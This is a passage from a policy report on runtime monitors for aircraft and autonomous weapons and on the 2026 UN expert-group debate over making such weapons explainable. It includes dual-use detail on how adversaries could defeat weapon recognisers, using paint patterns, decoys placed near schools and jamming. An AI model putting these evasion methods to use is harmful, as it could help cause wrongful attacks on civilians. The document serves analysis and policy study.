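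According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the difference may be one later rescue. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician maintaining the system's components in March 2026.

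Auto GCAS works without information about why the aircraft is diving. It performs the same manoeuvre whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or busy with something else. According to Air Combat Command, one of the system's design rules is that it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The pilot can also override it.

A newer monitor has held a boundary against someone who was trying to break through it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested theirs on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with 14 test scenarios over five flights. Instead of switching abruptly to the backup manoeuvre, it blends the manoeuvre with the pilot's commands. In simplified form,

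$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. The pilot flew at an invisible fence and, once the monitor had turned the aircraft parallel to it, kept trying to roll into the forbidden airspace. The aircraft stayed out. It also stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet.

The monitor did allow slight breaches of a third limit, which capped the acceleration the pilot feels at four times the force of gravity, because the engineers had used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. Any such guarantee holds only as far as the model matches the vehicle, as Hobbs and colleagues also warn. A human pilot flew every test, so the results do not show how the monitor works with an AI pilot, although the method requires no assumption about who or what gives the commands.

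Engineers who move this idea from aircraft to weapons face a difficulty, because a monitor can enforce only conditions that it can measure. It can easily measure position, speed, elapsed time and remaining warheads, as long as nobody deceives the navigation receiver. But to enforce a rule such as "do not attack a civilian bus", the monitor would need its own recogniser, which would also make errors.

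The backup must also be safe for other people. Pulling up is nearly always right for an F-16 about to hit the ground, but a one-way attack drone over a city, with a live warhead and little battery left, may have no harmless manoeuvre. A monitor with an accurate map of buildings might have kept the drone in Zaporizhzhia from hitting an apartment block, but it would still have been heading for a petrol station in a city.

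### The ethical governor

In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, with Ulam and Duncan, proposes a monitor for the decision to use lethal force. This governor is a separate component between the part of a robot that plans an attack and the part that carries it out. It holds constraints, written in formal logic, that represent the law of war and the rules of engagement. If a planned attack violates one, the governor blocks it, prompts the planning software to find another plan and alerts the operator.

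The ethical governor is named after the device that keeps an engine at a steady speed. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, a 2011 article in the journal Law, Innovation and Technology, calls the comparison "dangerously misleading". It argues that Arkin overlooks a clash of interests that the original governor did not involve. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a steady speed and has no reason to defeat the governor. An army that builds an ethical governor also wants to win, so it will sometimes want to hit a target that the governor blocks, and it can loosen the constraints because it writes them.

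Arkin's design includes some protection against this. He told Hyman, a science writer, that the system would send a message to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks, although the lawyers work for the same army. Arkin also said he did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use his design.

The governor also depends on the recogniser. Suppose one of its constraints forbids attacks on civilian vehicles. If the recogniser labels a bus "military truck", the governor finds no violation and permits the attack, even though every step of its logic is readable and correct. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) raises a different objection, arguing from mathematical logic that there are fundamental limits to how far anyone can program moral behaviour into a machine. For a weapon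 that recognises targets with a neural network, wrong labels would probably cause trouble long before those limits did.

### Weapons that withhold an attack

If the recogniser is unreliable on an image, the weapon should abstain, which means withholding the attack and, where possible, asking a person. A confidence threshold alone will not ensure this, since recognisers can assign high confidence to wrong labels. Engineers therefore add a detector of unfamiliar inputs. One common type compares the network's internal feature values for a new image with those for the training images, and the weapon abstains if the new values are too far from all of them.

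Engineers have to choose the limit beyond which the detector rejects a vehicle as unfamiliar. Suppose that, at the chosen limit, it accepts 95 per cent of familiar vehicles and rejects 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Among 1,000 familiar and 50 unfamiliar vehicles, it would unnecessarily reject 50 familiar ones and let 20 unfamiliar ones through to the recogniser. A stricter limit would stop more of those 20 but would also make the weapon abstain unnecessarily more often.

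The rejection rate depends heavily on which images the engineers test. A detector may reject nearly every picture of open sea and still accept most pictures of an unfamiliar model of bus, because the bus has wheels, a roof and a road under it, like the trucks in the training set. The recogniser can also mislabel familiar images. If the training images included both buses and muddy ground, the detector would probably accept a bus on mud, even if the recogniser mistook it for a truck.

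Abstaining can also lead to deaths. A drone that leaves a truck alone can usually find it again, but an air-defence system that withholds fire from an incoming missile may get its crew killed. A single rule for doubtful cases therefore cannot suit every weapon.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a recogniser's percentages into a list of possible labels. Engineers choose how often the list must include the correct label, say 90 per cent of the time, and the method calculates how long each list must be. A weapon could then abstain whenever the list contains more than one label.

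To set it up, engineers collect 99 labelled images that the recogniser has not seen in training. For each one they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the recogniser gave to the correct label. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

$$\lceil (99 + 1) \times 0.90 \rceil = 90$$

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.8. For each new image, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If the probabilities for an image are 0.55 for truck, 0.35 for bus and 0.10 for tractor, the list is "truck, bus", so the weapon withholds its attack.

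If the new image comes from the same mix of conditions as the 99, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with theirs. In 90 of those positions, the score is no higher than 0.8, so the list includes the correct label. This proof depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it holds even if the network is opaque.

However, a guarantee about the lists does not limit the share of attacks that are wrong, which is what an army cares about. Suppose the system processes 1,000 images and 100 of the lists leave out the correct label, as the 90 per cent target allows. If the weapon attacks only when the list is "truck" alone, and this happens 300 times, all 100 errors could be among those 300. A third of the attacks would then be wrong even though the method had met the guarantee. The errors could also all occur in towns or in snow, because the 90 per cent is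 an average over all conditions.

A higher target helps, but it needs more data. With 99 images, the method can support a target of at most 99 per cent, and a target of 99.9 per cent needs at least 999 images. A higher target also makes the lists longer, so the weapon abstains more often.

Conformal prediction cannot replace a detector of unfamiliar inputs either. The unfamiliar object in the earlier softmax example scored 84 per cent for truck. Only that label passes the 0.2 threshold, so the weapon would attack.

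An enemy who adapts breaks the guarantee because the new images no longer come from the same mix as the 99. If the enemy finds a paint pattern that lowers a truck's score for the correct label to 0.15 and uses it on every truck, none of their lists will include that label, and the rate will fall from 90 per cent to zero. The enemy could also aim for scores of 0.55 and 0.35, so that the weapon always withholds, or paint a decoy that scores 0.95 as a truck and park it beside a school. Collecting 99 new images would restore the guarantee only until the enemy changed the paint again.

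Some newer versions move the threshold after each mistake, which can keep the long-run error rate near its target even when conditions change. But they need the correct label soon after each image, and a weapon that has just destroyed the object, and often itself, can't supply that label.

### Motion that shows where a robot is going

People who supervise a weapon have a better chance of stopping a mistake if they can see it coming. In 2013 the roboticist Anca Dragan and her colleagues distinguished two properties of robot motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out quickly from the movement. (This sense of "predictable" concerns only the path, and is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report.)

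Predictability and legibility can conflict. If two cups stand side by side and a robot arm is going to pick up the right-hand one, the predictable path is nearly straight. The legible path swings out to the right early, which would look odd to someone who already knew the goal but shows other observers at once that the arm isn't reaching for the left-hand cup.

Suppose a drone 600 metres away is approaching a bus and a truck that are 40 metres apart. Straight paths to the two vehicles are only 20 metres apart at the halfway point, so a supervisor watching a map may not know which one the drone will hit until the last seconds. If the drone first moved well out to the side of its target, the supervisor could recognise a wrong target sooner and abort. This is easier for the supervisor than interpreting a heat map, because a person can see at a glance where an aircraft is heading.

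Legible motion shows the goal but not the reason for it, and it helps only a supervisor who is watching and has a working link. It also makes the flight longer and shows the enemy the goal too. It probably suits slow ground robots working among friendly troops better than attack drones.

### Deactivation and lost contact

Many weapons need a rule for what to do if they leave their permitted area, malfunction or lose contact with the operator. Boulanin and colleagues list stopping, returning to a set place and self-destruction as possible responses. Each has risks. A drone may be unable to find its way back if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation as well as the radio. If it lands and switches itself off, the enemy can study its target-recognition software. If it self-destructs, it may do so above a village.

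The rule for what a drone does when it loses contact also affects what the enemy gains from jamming. If the drone abandons its attack, a cheap jammer can protect a column of vehicles. If it continues alone, jamming prevents the only person who could have stopped a mistake from intervening.

Engineers can soften this choice by making permission expire. Suppose an operator must renew approval of a target every ten seconds. A drone flying at 30 metres per second can then travel at most 300 metres on an old approval. If the link fails just after a renewal, a drone 200 metres from the target completes the attack, while one two kilometres away turns back when the approval expires. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that, where the enemy cannot interfere, supervisors can also watch less closely during the flight to the area and concentrate on the time when the weapon is armed and searching.

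A drone that flies without any link, as in the attack reported in June 2026, must have every limit set before launch. The most dependable limit may be a timer on a separate circuit that disarms the warhead after, say, 15 minutes. It needs no radio, satellite signal or recogniser, and engineers can test it thousands of times on a bench. To choose the time well, someone needs to know how soon a bus could reach the area from the nearest town.

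## What governments have written about explainable weapons

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group adopts texts by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 member states can block a sentence. At several stages, the draft text said that autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Human Rights Watch, the report the group adopted in September 2026 mentions none of these properties.

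### How the clause came and went

The clause appeared in earlier drafts but was missing by the end of 2025. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft of 18 December, says states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects through testing, including realistic simulations, and training for commanders and operators. It also calls for "understandable human-machine interfaces". An army could meet all of this with an opaque recogniser, provided it tested the recogniser well and told its soldiers where it fails.

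The clause returned in the July 2026 draft report. The ICRC describes paragraph 39(c) as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how these weapons operate. Another paragraph prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC wanted to keep both paragraphs because together they put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the campaigner Bonnie Docherty also urged states to keep the four terms.

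| Date | Text | Paragraph | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Working draft | Part IV, 4 | Understanding through testing and training, with none of the four terms |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft report | 39(c) | All four terms |
| 2 September 2026 | Draft with the chair's suggested changes | 40(c) | All four terms, without the word "adequately" |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | 39(c) | Predictable, reliable and traceable |
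| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report | Probably 38 | None of the four terms, but people must be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects |

The paragraph numbers changed because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, rearranged and deleted other paragraphs. UNODA (2026) lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The number 38 is inferred because Türkiye, in a statement on the last day, referred to the paragraph on legal reviews as 37, and in the earlier drafts the paragraph on understanding came directly after it.

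### What each of the four words would do

Delegations debated the clause on 2 September. The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) are unofficial speech-recognition output with obvious errors (the abbreviation LAWS often appears as "laws" and sometimes as "loss"), so the positions given here are paraphrases.

Pakistan made the fullest case for keeping all four words. Another paragraph of the draft asked people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would be lawful. Pakistan argued that people can do this only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and that the judgement means little unless the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). Other paragraphs required states to hold individuals accountable and investigate incidents. Pakistan said neither would be possible after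 an attack unless designers had built in traceability and explainability.

Pakistan said that each term had its own purpose, but it gave the same purpose for the last two. In the example of the bus, a complete log might be enough to hold the people who launched the drone responsible. An inquiry would need to know the reason for the label to judge whether the designers should have foreseen the mistake. Pakistan's argument about accountability therefore supports traceability more strongly than explainability.

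The United Kingdom also saw an overlap between the two terms but wanted to keep "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, it warned that delegations might misunderstand "traceable". As a technical term, the word generally means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, rather than tracing an attack back to a responsible person. Because this meaning is closely related to explainability, the British delegation suggested that the text would be clearer if it used only that term.

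The British proposal also said that a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. That covers designers, legal reviewers and commanders. It does not clearly cover outside investigators, who would benefit more from a traceability requirement.

### Terms without agreed definitions

Russia objected that nobody had settled what predictability, traceability and explainability mean or how states would apply them. It offered to work on definitions, either in the clause itself or separately, but said that without them it would have difficulty accepting the terms. The United Arab Emirates likewise said that the terms had no agreed technical or legal definition and that the text should not treat them as absolute technical requirements, though it still wanted an appropriate level of predictability and reliability.

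The complaint has some basis, because even the ICRC uses "predictability" in two senses, and "explainability" could mean anything from a heat map of one image to a general description of a target profile. A state that agreed to explainability could not be sure which of these it had promised.

The next day, a representative of Nottingham University offered definitions of four terms, according to the United Nations transcript. Traceability would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Reliability would be the probability that the weapon functions correctly. Predictability would mean being able to anticipate its outputs and behaviour in foreseeable conditions, and explainability would mean understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in those conditions.

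These definitions would have made the clause easier to apply, but the last one is weak. Someone who has watched a recogniser in thousands of trials might claim to understand its behaviour and performance without knowing why it assigns any of its labels. So even with an agreed definition, the clause might not have required weapons to be "explainable" in the sense most people would expect. The proposal also came a day before the group's mandate ran out, while the chair was asking delegations to limit themselves to a few points.

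### How predictable is predictable enough

In July the draft called for weapons that were "adequately" predictable and reliable. The chair then removed "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous, and extended the predictability requirement from the weapon's operation to its effects.

Türkiye replied that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and that no complex system could offer the guarantee the unqualified wording seemed to demand. It asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible". Singapore supported bringing back "adequately" or "sufficiently" because delegations kept asking what standard the clause set. Australia also wanted a qualifier, so that the clause would require a weapon to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply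 with the law.

The evidence from testing supports these three governments, because no number of error-free trials can prove that a weapon will never make a mistake. Without a qualifier, the clause would either prohibit every weapon that recognises images or, more probably, lead governments to interpret "predictable" loosely.

The word "adequately" on its own has the opposite problem, because each government can decide what is adequate. One might accept a recogniser that misidentifies one bus in 1,000, and another might accept one that misidentifies one in 20. Australia's version limits this freedom a little, because an error rate measured on a desert test range would not inform a commander's judgement about a busy road.

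Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than most delegations, supported the clause. It said the requirement was common sense because anyone who uses such a weapon responsibly wants it to be predictable and reliable. It did not make the same case for traceability or explainability.

### The American objection

The United States said the clause raised serious concerns. It objected first to the sentence introducing the clause, arguing that international humanitarian law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It was willing to use some of the terms if the text explained how they related to distinction, proportionality and precautions.

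Its redraft kept reliability but dropped predictability, traceability and explainability. Under the redraft, states should, as appropriate, ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and can use it in compliance with the rules on attack. They would do this by testing the weapon's reliability, including that of the functions that identify, select and engage targets.

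The American statement about existing law is defensible, so the clause should not claim to restate that law. But the group's task was to formulate elements of a possible new instrument, which can contain duties that existing law lacks. The objection is therefore not enough reason for states to reject the clause.

Testing only for reliability would also leave a gap, because a weapon can do well on average and still have a weakness such as the one with snow-covered vehicles. The American text called for an understanding of the weapon's limitations, which might cover this case, but the only method it named was testing, including simulations.

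### The last two days

The chair had asked delegations to look for a compromise on the clause instead of arguing over whether to delete it. On the morning of 3 September he circulated a revised draft that kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". The United Kingdom had suggested keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable". The draft also seems to have restored the qualifier "adequately", because the Nottingham representative complained that "adequately reliable" was unclear.

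A smaller change may matter as much. The December text asked states to ensure that people understand a weapon, while the new text asked them to ensure that people can understand it. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, the chair explained that states can hardly ensure that people actually understand a weapon. The American redraft of the day before had made the same change. Suppose a drone's designers know that it relies on muddy ground and say so in a manual that the commander never opened. Under the December text, the state would have failed to ensure that the commander understood the weapon, but under the new text it could reply that the commander was able to.

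Chile regretted the loss of "explainable" but said it would still join the consensus. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, saw no reason for the deletion and said that explainability had always belonged with reliability, predictability and traceability. Peru, which had asked for explainability the day before, now praised the text for keeping the other three terms. Most of the governments that spoke wanted to protect the draft as a whole. The process needs consensus, and the supporters of explainability were in a weak position because reaching an agreed text mattered more to them than restoring the word.

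The three remaining terms were removed before the group adopted its report. The chair dates the adoption to Friday 4 September, while AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the countries agreed on Saturday. The dates may differ because the chair decided on Friday to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

Shortly before the report was adopted, Türkiye said that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, according to the United Nations transcript. Under that reading, a government whose citizens died in a drone strike could not use the report to demand the model's weights or training images from the state that launched the drone.

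Austria was among the governments that accepted the result with regret. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute to a text that had taken three years.

### National and alliance rules

Several of the governments that resisted the clause or wanted to weaken it had already accepted similar wording in their own policies. In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems must be "traceable". Under this principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates, and people should be able to audit its methods, data sources and design documents.

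In practice, the principle mainly requires record-keeping and training. After an attack on a bus, a military investigator should be able to find out which images engineers used to train the recogniser, which version the drone carried and what the tests had shown. It does not require anyone to be able to say why the recogniser labelled the bus a truck. It also gives rights only to the Department's relevant personnel, not to the victims or their government.

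Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, designers of autonomous weapons should use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree that fits the possible consequences of a failure. The United States therefore probably objected in Geneva more to an international requirement than to explainability itself. The Department was under orders in 2026 to update the directive, so this wording may change.

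NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a principle called "explainability and traceability", the two words that were most disputed in Geneva. It says that AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent, and it refers to review methods and to verification and validation procedures, which either NATO or its member states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Türkiye, may carry out. The principle's effect on a national weapon depends on the government that owns it, because that government can do the checking itself and decide what counts as appropriate.

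The British rules are the most specific about people. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy includes a principle of "understanding", which requires relevant individuals to understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs appropriately, and designers to plan for this from the start. How much a person must understand depends on their role. An operator may need to know where a system works, how it can fail and when not to use it. A directive of November 2024, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turns the policy's principles into duties within the ministry. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers who answer for their use of AI, and project teams must assess and document ethical risks throughout a system's life.

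The British policy comes closest of the three to requiring explanations, because it mentions outputs as well as systems. This matches the position the United Kingdom took in Geneva. But a project team could argue that an operator appropriately understands the recogniser's outputs if they know its error rates on open ground and in towns.

All three policies rely on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", much as Australia, Singapore and Türkiye wanted "adequately" in the international clause. Such a qualifier works better inside one ministry, where a senior officer can decide what is appropriate for a particular weapon and refuse to approve it, than under the convention, where no official has that power over 128 states.

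### The votes and the new mandate

In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The result was close to that of the year before, when the full Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Five opponents cannot stop a resolution in the Assembly, whereas a single state can stop one under the convention. These Assembly resolutions do not bind states. The 2026 vote was also on autonomous weapons in general, so it does not show how many governments want these weapons to be explainable.

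The experts' report had recommended that the convention's review conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that more discussion alone would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text. Of these, 66 belonged to the convention, slightly more than half of its members.

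The conference closed on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument, but it did not decide the instrument's legal status. The mandate goes beyond the discussions Russia had asked for but does not guarantee the treaty Austria wanted. The result could be a protocol, which would bind the states that join it, or a non-binding political document.

If the new talks start from the September text, governments that want explainability will have to persuade all the others to put it back. Russia's offer to work on definitions gives them one way to begin. They would have to settle whether "explainable" means a reason for each output or a general account of what makes the weapon attack, and who is entitled to the explanation.
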